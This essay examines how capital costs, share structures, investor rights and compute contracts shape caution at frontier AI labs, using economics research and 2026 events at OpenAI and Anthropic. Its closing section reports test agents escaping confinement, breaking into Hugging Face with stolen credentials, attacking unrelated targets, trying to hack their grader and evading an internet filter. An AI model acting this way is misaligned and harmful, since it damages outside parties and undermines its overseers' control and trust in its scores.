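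Hartzmark and Shue tested how firms' emissions respond to the cost of capital. Firms can raise money more easily after their shares do well, but cleaner production might itself lift a firm's share price, so they used the returns of other firms in the same industry, which one firm's emissions should not affect. Because an industry boom also increases sales, they ran three further tests to isolate the cost of capital. The first used direct estimates of each firm's cost of capital. The second looked at firms with dangerously high debts, whose financing costs should fall most in a boom. The third used changes in investors' appetite for dividends, since a stronger appetite makes capital cheaper for firms that pay large ones. In all three, heavy polluters became cleaner when capital got cheaper and dirtier when it got more expensive, while clean firms hardly changed.

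Their explanation is that cleaner production tends to cost money now and pay off later. Suppose, with invented figures, that two projects cost a cement maker the same amount. The dirty one pays $100 million after one year and the clean one pays $130 million after four. If investors require a 5 per cent annual return, the clean project is worth $107 million today and the dirty one $95 million. At 10 per cent, the clean project is worth $89 million and the dirty one $91 million, so the firm switches to the dirty one. Something similar happened in late 2023, when the Danish wind developer Ørsted cancelled two large projects off New Jersey. Its head of US operations blamed the rise in interest rates.

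Most of the changes in financing costs that Hartzmark and Shue studied did not come from ethically motivated investors. A firm might respond differently if it expected such investors to reward it for improving. Hartzmark and Shue accept this possibility but found that the reward was weak. Sustainable funds mostly rewarded large percentage cuts in emissions, which are easy for a firm that emits little, and they rewarded clean firms more than dirty ones for the same percentage cut. The result also concerns emissions per unit of output, and a firm's total emissions still fall if capital becomes expensive enough to make it shrink.

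When an AI lab holds a model back until its monitoring is ready, its choice resembles the clean project, because it loses revenue now for a benefit that comes later, if at all. A lab short of cash for its compute bills has the same reason as the cement maker to prefer whatever earns money soonest, so a higher cost of capital could make it less careful with each model. But a frontier training run is also a huge expense that pays off late, unlike the cement maker's dirty project, which paid off quickly. A higher cost of capital should therefore also lead a lab to train fewer or smaller models. Nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

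The finding probably applies best to a lab in financial trouble. It is a reason for funders not to express disapproval by offering slightly worse terms, since the lab would still get the money and be in more of a hurry to earn it back. Hartzmark and Shue suggest engaging with polluters or directing capital to those that make real cuts in pollution. The equivalent for a lab would be cheaper funding in return for a specific safeguard, which requires a funder that the lab needs and that can check whether the safeguard exists.

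### What happens to inventors when a company goes public

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) studied how a company's research changes after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Comparing listed companies with private ones would not show this, because a company may choose to list just after a breakthrough, and its next inventions will probably be less impressive whether or not it lists.

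Bernstein instead compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), in an account of the research, notes that the two groups used underwriters of similar quality, and an underwriter's quality often indicates the quality of the company. But a company might have withdrawn because its managers had learned that a product was failing, in which case its later research would have suffered anyway.

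To deal with this, Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ, a stock index with many technology companies. After a company files for an IPO, its bankers spend some weeks collecting orders from investors, which is called book-building. If the NASDAQ falls sharply during those weeks, the company is much more likely to withdraw. Babina, who later used the method to study companies' staff, measures the NASDAQ's return over the 60 days after filing. The company cannot know what the market will do in that period, and a brief fall is unlikely to change the quality of its research years later, except by stopping the IPO. Economists call a variable an instrument if it affects the outcome only by changing whether some event happens, in this case the IPO.

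As an invented example, suppose 100 companies file just before the market rises, and 90 of them list. Another 100 file just before it falls, and 70 list. Some years later, the first group's patents have an average novelty score of 64 and the second group's have 72. If the groups differ only in the luck of their timing, then good timing led to 20 extra listings per 100 companies and lowered the average score by 8 points. If timing affected research only through listing, those extra listings lowered the scores of the companies involved by 8/0.2, or 40 points, on average. This figure applies to companies whose IPO depended on the state of the market, and may not hold for those that would have listed or withdrawn regardless.

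Bernstein measured novelty by how often later patents cited a company's patents. In a 2011 version of the paper, he estimated that going public reduced novelty by 50 per cent relative to companies that stayed private. The Stanford account reports that listed companies' citations per patent fell by about 40 per cent over five years, with no change at the private companies. Bernstein also found that skilled inventors left after the IPO and that those who remained became less productive. The listed companies continued to innovate by hiring new people and buying inventions from outside, but less of their best work came from the original staff.

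The main weakness is that almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 took place in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. The crash could have affected later research in ways that have nothing to do with listing. For example, inventors at the companies that withdrew may have stayed because few other companies were hiring, which would make going public look more harmful than it was. But private companies may also have struggled to raise money after the crash, which would make going public look less harmful.

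If a lab lists its shares, the departures are the part of the result most likely to recur. Before an IPO, a researcher may be unable to sell her stock and may forfeit some of it if she resigns. Once she can sell, leaving costs her less, so a threat to leave becomes more credible.

Whether an IPO would make a lab's research more or less dangerous is much harder to infer. Patent citations measure how original an invention is, but an unoriginal plan to train the same kind of model on ten times as much compute could still be risky. The effect of an IPO also depends on who controls the lab. If managers avoid uncertain projects because they fear the stock market's reaction, a founder with most of the votes has less reason to do so. But founder control doesn't stop employees from selling their shares and resigning.

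### What scientists give up in pay

If researchers will accept less money from a lab that behaves as they wish, the lab has a financial reason to behave that way. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (1999) looked for a similar trade-off in job offers to postdoctoral biologists. Some of the hiring firms let employees publish in scientific journals, and others did not.

Salary surveys can hide the pay that scientists give up to publish, because the best scientists tend to get both more pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong scientist has offers of $120,000 from a firm that forbids publishing and $90,000 from one that allows it, while a weaker scientist has offers of $80,000 and $60,000. Each would give up 25 per cent of her pay to publish. If the strong scientist takes the job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes the job that forbids it, a survey would show salaries of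 $90,000 with publishing and $80,000 without, and publishing would appear to raise pay.

Stern avoided this mistake by comparing offers made to the same person. He found that firms that let their scientists publish paid 25 per cent less on average. The result held when he left out offers from universities, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same scientist.

Scientists may accept part of this discount as an investment in their careers. Publishing makes a scientist better known and may raise her pay in her next job, so she could take the lower offer without caring about science for its own sake. The sample also included only people who had stayed in research after their doctorates, and they probably valued publishing more than most employees would.

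Stern's finding should also apply to AI researchers' freedom to publish, since publications build a reputation in their field too. There is less reason to expect researchers to give up as much pay for safety, because delaying a training run mostly benefits outsiders, while a paper benefits the researcher who writes it. A researcher may still value the delay highly, especially if she believes the run could cause a catastrophe, but we cannot estimate how highly from biologists' job offers.

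A firm's environmental sustainability largely benefits people outside the firm. In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2021) used administrative records matching Swedish employees to their employers and found that workers earned about 10 per cent less in more environmentally sustainable sectors. The gap was larger for white-collar workers and people with high cognitive skills. They also tracked how pay changed when workers moved to a more sustainable employer. Clark (2023), in *Workers will accept lower pay at environmentally sustainable firms*, puts the gap at between 9 and 15 per cent for similar workers doing the same job, and reports that it has widened since 2001.

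Better working hours or career prospects could also explain why people accept lower pay at sustainable firms. Krueger and colleagues tested both explanations and judged them unlikely. Oil and mining companies may also pay more because they are more profitable and share some of the profit with their staff. People who change jobs are not a random group either, since some move because they lost a job or want a different life.

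Even an accurate wage gap would not measure how much people care. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* illustrates this with men who want coffee at work and women who want tea. If both drinks cost employers the same, neither group has to accept lower pay to get its favourite. Likewise, if careful AI labs had more vacancies than there were researchers who preferred such labs, the labs would also have to attract people with no preference, who would not accept a pay cut. The wage gap would disappear even though the other researchers cared as much as before.

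The Swedish wage gap should still run in the same direction at AI labs, since AI researchers are highly skilled and many can choose their employer. But the gap also shows that less sustainable firms can find staff if they pay enough. If a reckless lab spent $20 billion a year on compute and $4 billion on staff, raising everyone's pay by 10 per cent would add $400 million, less than 2 per cent of the total. It could probably afford that. Staff would have far more influence if a few people were indispensable and refused to work on the project at any salary. Krueger and colleagues' averages across ordinary jobs cannot show how common such people are.

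### Cutting pollution before a law requires it

A founder with a majority of the votes can overrule other shareholders but not a legislature, so studies of expected regulation may apply to frontier labs better than studies of shareholders do. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that firms restrain themselves to discourage people from campaigning for a law, which works because campaigning is expensive.

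Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would cut toxic releases by 100 tons and that residents value each ton cut at $100,000. The law is worth $10 million to them, but campaigning for it would cost $4 million, for a net gain of $6 million. If firms voluntarily cut 60 tons, the residents get the same $6 million without campaigning and have no reason to start, and the firms avoid cutting the other 40 tons. If better organisation lowers the cost of a campaign to $1 million, the firms must cut 90 tons to prevent one.

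To test this, Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that an increase in membership led firms to reduce their releases. Their model also shows when voluntary restraint leaves nobody worse off than before. In the example, the residents do as well as they would have under the law, and the firms save money.

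Membership of conservation groups is an imperfect measure of the threat of a new law. Members may also boycott products, complain to local managers or work at the plant themselves, and firms could have been responding to any of these. The result is therefore better evidence that organised public concern changes firms' conduct than that the prospect of a law does so on its own.

The same basic incentive should apply to AI labs, since a lab that expects a strict law can gain by voluntarily doing enough to make the law seem unnecessary. But this reasoning holds only if the public can tell how much firms have done. Regulators can count tons of a chemical, but they have no comparable figure for the risk from AI agents doing research inside a lab. A lab might therefore discourage a law with a precaution that looks impressive but achieves little. It would also have less reason to act if it expected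 lawmakers to do nothing, or if lobbying against the law were cheaper than taking precautions.

### A voluntary code in the chemical industry

In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) explains that the American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image. Members had to follow codes on preventing pollution and running plants safely, but the programme originally had no way to enforce them.

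King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of such programmes expected members to improve as good practice became normal in the industry. Critics expected firms to join for the reputation and change nothing. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, Duke University's student newspaper, that the research covered 1,500 chemical companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. According to the newspaper's report, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), members improved more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

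Members of Responsible Care may have differed from other companies before they joined. A company with a bad record has more to gain from a better reputation, so the programme could have attracted firms that were already slow to improve. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables for a company's decision to join, much as Bernstein did for the decision to list. They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. In earlier work, they had found that members did not reduce their pollution relative to equivalent non-members. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) class the later paper, along with King and Lenox's, among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive. They add that other researchers consider some voluntary programmes quite effective, so the failure of Responsible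 Care does not prove that all such programmes fail.

The results for accidents were more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and found that the programme improved members' safety. Their instrument was the pressure a firm faced from pollution regulators. This pressure made the firm more likely to join but, they argue, did not otherwise affect accidents at its plants. That assumption is open to doubt, because a firm closely scrutinised for its pollution might become more careful in general.

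If both results are right, the difference may lie in who bears the harm. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. Companies may have followed the safety code because they already had good reason to prevent accidents. A voluntary code for AI labs would likewise probably do more to stop an agent from deleting a lab's own software than to prevent harm to people outside the lab.

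A voluntary code might work better for frontier labs than it did for chemical companies because there are so few labs. Lenox points out that the whole industry often suffers when firms fail to regulate themselves, so each firm is tempted to leave self-regulation to others. One small chemical company among more than a thousand has little effect on its industry's reputation, but a serious accident at one frontier lab could lead to strict laws for all of them, including the lab that caused it. Each lab therefore has more reason to behave well and to press its rivals to do the same. But the labs would still need to know what their rivals were doing, and they keep much of their most advanced work secret.

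Outside checks could help with this. In 2005, Responsible Care began requiring every member to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King and Lenox studied the programme before that change, so their result is stronger evidence against promises that nobody outside the lab can check than against a code with independent auditors and a penalty for failing the audit.

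## What financing contracts and company charters allow investors to demand

An investor who dislikes a lab's plans can complain or sell. A contract or charter may give her stronger options, such as taking her money back or casting a vote that binds the managers. A supplier can also have power if the lab owes it money regardless of what the lab decides. OpenAI had to settle such rights to change its legal form, and Anthropic had to disclose them to sell shares to the public.

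### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board controlled the company and a cap limited what investors could earn. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. Investors who wanted ordinary shares needed OpenAI to change this structure.

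Investors made OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a condition of their funding. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The press reported that the investment could turn into debt if OpenAI did not convert within two years. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment, so missing the deadline could have left OpenAI owing billions. In spring 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank led a second round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. By September, private share sales valued OpenAI at $500 billion, but Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, noted that much still depended on the conversion.

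OpenAI also needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its offices, because both protect charitable assets. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control, but in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, it announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. The attorneys general let the conversion go ahead in October. Investors received ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, with no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

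The attorneys general set out their conditions in a Delaware statement of no objection and a California memorandum of understanding. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A Safety and Security Committee answers to the foundation instead of the company. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models and can require precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its information. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

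It is hard to tell how much the investors' conditions changed what OpenAI did. Its leaders also wanted ordinary shares, because they planned to raise far more money, and they might well have converted the company without a deadline. OpenAI's retreat in May 2025 is better evidence of influence, because it gave up something it had publicly said it wanted. But the attorneys general may not have been the only cause, since Elon Musk was suing to stop the conversion and former employees had petitioned against it.

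The investors also gained no say over training. Their conditions concerned the company's legal form, and the only new power to stop a model went to a committee that must ignore their returns. The strongest measure named in the agreements is halting a release. OpenAI may never release a model that does research inside the company, and it is unclear whether the committee could stop that research through its power to require precautions.

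### Votes at Anthropic

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that an American company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It amended the prospectus in November and listed its shares later that month. There are five classes of share, which IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe:

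| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters put to shareholders | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A narrow set of questions | No |
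| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Class F is a single share that keeps 50.1 per cent of the votes however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four founders can therefore outvote the other three and all the remaining shareholders together. If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if one founder left, the other six split three against three, and Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal would pass.

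The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each holds about 3.2 per cent of that class after the offering, which carries 1.6 per cent of all votes. If all seven voted together, they would control about 61 per cent of all votes.

The founders gained this control late. Anthropic's first draft, filed confidentially in June, contained no founder share and left the trust as the main centre of control. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven versions and shows that a later draft added the share. Investors had supplied $141 billion by the end of June, yet they accepted a minority of the votes. The drafts cannot show whether they did so because they had little bargaining power or because they trusted the founders.

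Founder control has no expiry date, but a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. When the transition ends, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. The board then divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used staggered terms to deter hostile takeovers, because a buyer needs more than one annual election to replace a majority of the directors.

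The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They choose a majority of the board, but they have no vote on ordinary matters and do not set strategy. They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and would have to replace enough directors for the new board to do so. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

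thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and doubts that the trust is a body for AI safety at all, though he thinks it good at ordinary governance. If he is right, the trust can protect a cautious management from impatient shareholders, but it would struggle to restrain founders and staff who agreed on going faster. A formal power can also fail once somebody uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and within five days Microsoft, other investors and the staff had pressed it into taking him back.

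Employees vote through Class E. According to thezvi, the number of votes depends almost entirely on how many of their shares employees have pledged to charity. Employees no longer profit when shares they have given away rise in price, so the rule favours people with less money at stake. Most companies do not offer their staff this kind of formal say, but the votes cover only special questions and end when the founders' share does.

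Google and Amazon supplied much of Anthropic's early capital, but they cannot use their Class N shares to elect a director or support a resolution. The size of an investment is therefore a poor guide to formal control. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and regain their votes.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation also weakens investors' legal claims, because its directors must weigh the interests of other people the company affects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the prospectus that the directors' decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to weigh other interests, so a member of the public who thinks a training run endangers her cannot. At a listed company,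 shareholders need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth to sue.

Concentrating votes in the founders could make caution more likely. In the earlier example, a delay costs a lab $5 billion and spares outsiders $50 billion in expected harm. A founder with 3.2 per cent of the company would lose $160 million, and would favour the delay if λ, the weight given to other people's welfare, were above about 0.0035. A funder with 20 per cent needed a λ of about 0.02. The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which cuts each founder's personal loss to $32 million and the required λ to about 0.0007. But money may not be their main motive. In the race model, a founder who believes that the world is much safer with Anthropic in front has a high e, and giving away shares does not reduce it.

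### Votes at Meta and other listed companies

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Unlike Anthropic's founders, he needs no colleague's agreement, and no trust chooses Meta's board. In October 2026 Meta announced plans to give shareholders new non-voting shares, and a shareholder challenged the plan in court, according to Legal 500. Such shares let a founder sell part of his stake and keep his votes.

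Other shareholders can still propose resolutions at a company's annual meeting. In 2024, a request that Meta report on misinformation from generative AI won about 17 per cent of the votes. Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent, so at least 43 per cent of the votes outside his control went to the resolution. A similar request won about 18 per cent at Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the two founders control roughly half the votes.

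Founder control does not fully explain these defeats. No single shareholder controls Microsoft, yet only about 21 per cent of the votes in December 2023 supported a report on AI and misinformation. In February 2024, about 37.5 per cent of the votes at Apple supported a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Such resolutions are usually advisory, so management could have declined even if they had passed. They also asked only for reports, which cost little, and gave shareholders no say over training or the automation of research.

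A failed shareholder resolution may still identify a real risk. For years, shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the same issue. The payment evidently came from legal claims rather than the resolutions. If a lab's founders hold most of the votes, a shareholder's warning may likewise matter most as evidence in a later lawsuit.

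### What Anthropic told investors about automated research, safety and staff

Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has more reason to choose its words carefully there than in an essay. thezvi reads Anthropic's IPO filing as putting recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds AI, at the core of the business plan, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals without it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes two dangers that Anthropic warned investors about. A model could pass its flaws on to later models, where people would find them hard to detect or repair, and new models could arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

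These disclosures do not oblige Anthropic to automate its research at any particular speed, but they do affect what investors can complain about later. An investor who bought shares expecting rapid automation could object if Anthropic abandoned the plan, although Anthropic has warned that its public purpose may lead it to delay or forgo opportunities. An investor who lost money because the share price fell after an accident would also have been warned of that risk. The prospectus thus leaves managers a good deal of freedom to automate quickly or slowly.

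Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so outsiders would bear any damage beyond what Anthropic is worth. Investors therefore have a reason to worry about accidents that would ruin the company, but no financial reason to care how much further the damage goes.

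The prospectus is less informative about how much Anthropic spends on safety. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. This breakdown does not list safety research separately. Anthropic treats its computers as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Investors therefore cannot use these figures to judge whether a promised shift towards safety has happened.

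Anthropic's statements to investors also don't commit it to slowing down alone. thezvi reads them as committing Anthropic to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the lab, whatever its rivals do, but as making the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing the frontier conditional on industry-wide action. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He wants stronger action, so he may be quick to find such omissions, but the condition matches what Anthropic has argued in public.

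Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and its revenue over the previous year was more than $6.6 million per employee. That average is a poor measure of any one employee's leverage, and the rules on selling shares matter more. Most holders must wait 180 days after the listing, but directors, officers and certain employees can sell some shares on the first day of trading and more in later stages. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) counts about 23 possible dates or events that would release shares for sale.

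Any departures like those Bernstein found after listings may therefore be gradual at Anthropic. An employee thinking of leaving in protest may stay until the next share release date, and any stock she has not yet earned will give her a reason to stay longer.

### Compute commitments

Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic has contracted to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If Anthropic uses less capacity than it promised to buy from Google, it must "pay Google the difference", according to an earlier draft quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. If it became more cautious and used only $100 billion worth, it would still owe Google the other $14.5 billion.

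News reports have given very different totals for these commitments, because they counted different things:

| Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements |
| At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners in the September draft |
| $782–807 billion | All the deals named in the October prospectus, including maximums and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total of contractual obligations on 2 November |
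| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 10 November |

The September total is the easiest to reproduce. It is the sum of $161.2 billion for equipment leases connected with the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. Without xAI and AMD, the sum is $413.7 billion, or 80 per cent of the total, which matches the share that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

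The figure of about $450 billion, which thezvi cites from the *Wall Street Journal*, probably leaves out the Broadcom leases. The *Journal* listed $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31 billion for Microsoft and up to $86 billion for two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda, and mentioned other deals. Those four amounts total up to $338 billion, or $458.5 billion with the newer maximum of $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called.

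Tom's Hardware reached its higher total by including the Broadcom leases, the AMD deal and between $125 billion and $150 billion for chips due from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic's own total is higher still, probably because it covers leases and other deals that the prospectus does not name. According to National Law Review, Anthropic's total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed price. Including these payments would bring the total in the 2 November amendment to between $1.05 trillion and $1.07 trillion.

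Most of that money falls due too late to affect a decision about next month's training run. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At the end of September 2026, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover that year's payments with about half left over. Anthropic therefore does not currently have to release a model to avoid running out of money.

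The contract with SpaceXAI shows what a pause would cost in rent. The price will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is $37.2 billion a year, so six weeks cost

$37.2 billion × 42/365 ≈ $4.3 billion

Anthropic owes this sum whether or not it pauses. The cost of a pause is the value of what the computers would have produced, and it depends on whether Anthropic can use them for something else. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more computing capacity than it can supply, so if it stopped a training run, it could in principle use some of the machines to serve them. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar spent on serving brought in almost $7. Even if the freed machines earned only a fifth as much per dollar, the revenue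 would cover their rent. A short pause in training could therefore cost much less than $4.3 billion, provided that the machines suited the work and enough customers were waiting. A pause that also stopped customers from using the models would cost far more.

Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contracts more easily than most of the others. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the contracts could end in late April and late June at the earliest. Anthropic is therefore not committed to paying the full $120.5 billion. At the full price, 90 days cost about $9.2 billion. Anthropic can generally leave the Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

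A right to cancel also gives the supplier power. From early 2027, SpaceXAI, a rival lab that trains the Grok models, will be able to withdraw computers from Anthropic at three months' notice. According to an unconfirmed note in November, the contract would not last beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company has reported a cancellation. Anthropic's long contracts with Google and Amazon protect it more from such pressure but give it less freedom to scale down.

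The strongest pressure probably comes from the size of the later bills. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic needs to grow to afford what it has ordered, and a lab that falls behind its rivals may not grow fast enough. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter largely to a period when customers found its models less impressive than its competitors'. If so, Anthropic could afford a few weeks' pause, but several years of slower progress while its rivals continued would put the later payments at risk.

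One financing contract also penalises slow growth directly. Under a March 2026 deal, Anthropic can borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to help pay for its leased equipment, using convertible notes that Broadcom can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the interest rate is 9 per cent, but rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, the increase would cost $1.68 billion a year. If Anthropic missed the conditions, Broadcom could also exchange the notes for shares at 15 per cent below the market price.

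This clause can influence Anthropic even if Broadcom has no opinion about AI safety. If delaying a model caused Anthropic to miss the conditions, it would pay the same penalty as if the model had sold badly. The clause raises Anthropic's cost of capital when caution has already reduced its revenue, and Hartzmark and Shue's work on polluters suggests that more expensive capital can make a company favour quick returns. But Anthropic might not borrow the full amount, and if its revenue is far above the required level, a short delay would not incur the penalty.

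Safe Superintelligence, a lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, set out to avoid such pressures, announcing that it would sell nothing until it had built safe superintelligence. Investors still gave it $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Some investors will evidently fund a well-known researcher with no prospect of early revenue.

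That is much weaker evidence that investors would be as patient with a frontier lab. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and the $3 billion would cover about 15 days of that. Sutskever said in late 2025 that his company might release something earlier than planned. The company's investment agreements are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether its funders have a right to insist on a product or have simply agreed to wait.

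## Pauses, delays and releases in 2026, set against the money at stake

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed planned work. Both were also raising money or preparing to, which allows a comparison of what each lab gave up with how investors responded. The July break-in at Hugging Face complicates that comparison.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the site's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei notes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to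 hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but he worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Other labs had similar accidents. KTVU lists three break-ins by Anthropic's models, three by Google's Gemini and one by Meta's Muse. Anthropic found its cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its cases, which dated from May, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

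The accidents could explain the pauses even without influence from investors or staff, since a lab that has just lost control of a model has an obvious reason to repair its test environments before training a stronger one. This explanation fits OpenAI best, because OpenAI had the most serious accident and stopped the most work. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic's longest delay came four months after it disclosed its break-ins, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

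### The costly decisions

Two of the decisions in the table concern reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage that follows pre-training. The model practises tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. It practises in a simulated setting called an RL environment, often with tools such as a web browser.

| Date in 2026 | Decision and scope | Stated reason | Likely cost | Money around that time |
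|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week stop to RL training of its latest models meant for release, and holds back its largest planned RL run | The break-in, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | "Significant costs and delays" to research, with no figure | OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports a stop of several weeks to its riskier RL environments, and a halt to outside hacking tests | Better alignment and security | Some training time | Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus in June |
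| 11 September | OpenAI rules out a stock market listing in 2026 | Safety and alignment work | Later access to public investors | OpenAI's finance chief had told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 |
| About 25 September | OpenAI stops other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, with no end date | An agent evaded an internet filter during training | Harm to its competitive position, by its own account | On 29 September Bloomberg reports that OpenAI wants at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion |
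| 28 September | OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Sales of one model, with GPT-6 Astra still available | The same fundraising |
| 30 November | Anthropic moves pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and says it has postponed some releases | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks of progress, and some sales | Anthropic had listed on 19 November, and its shares rise 15.9 per cent on the day |
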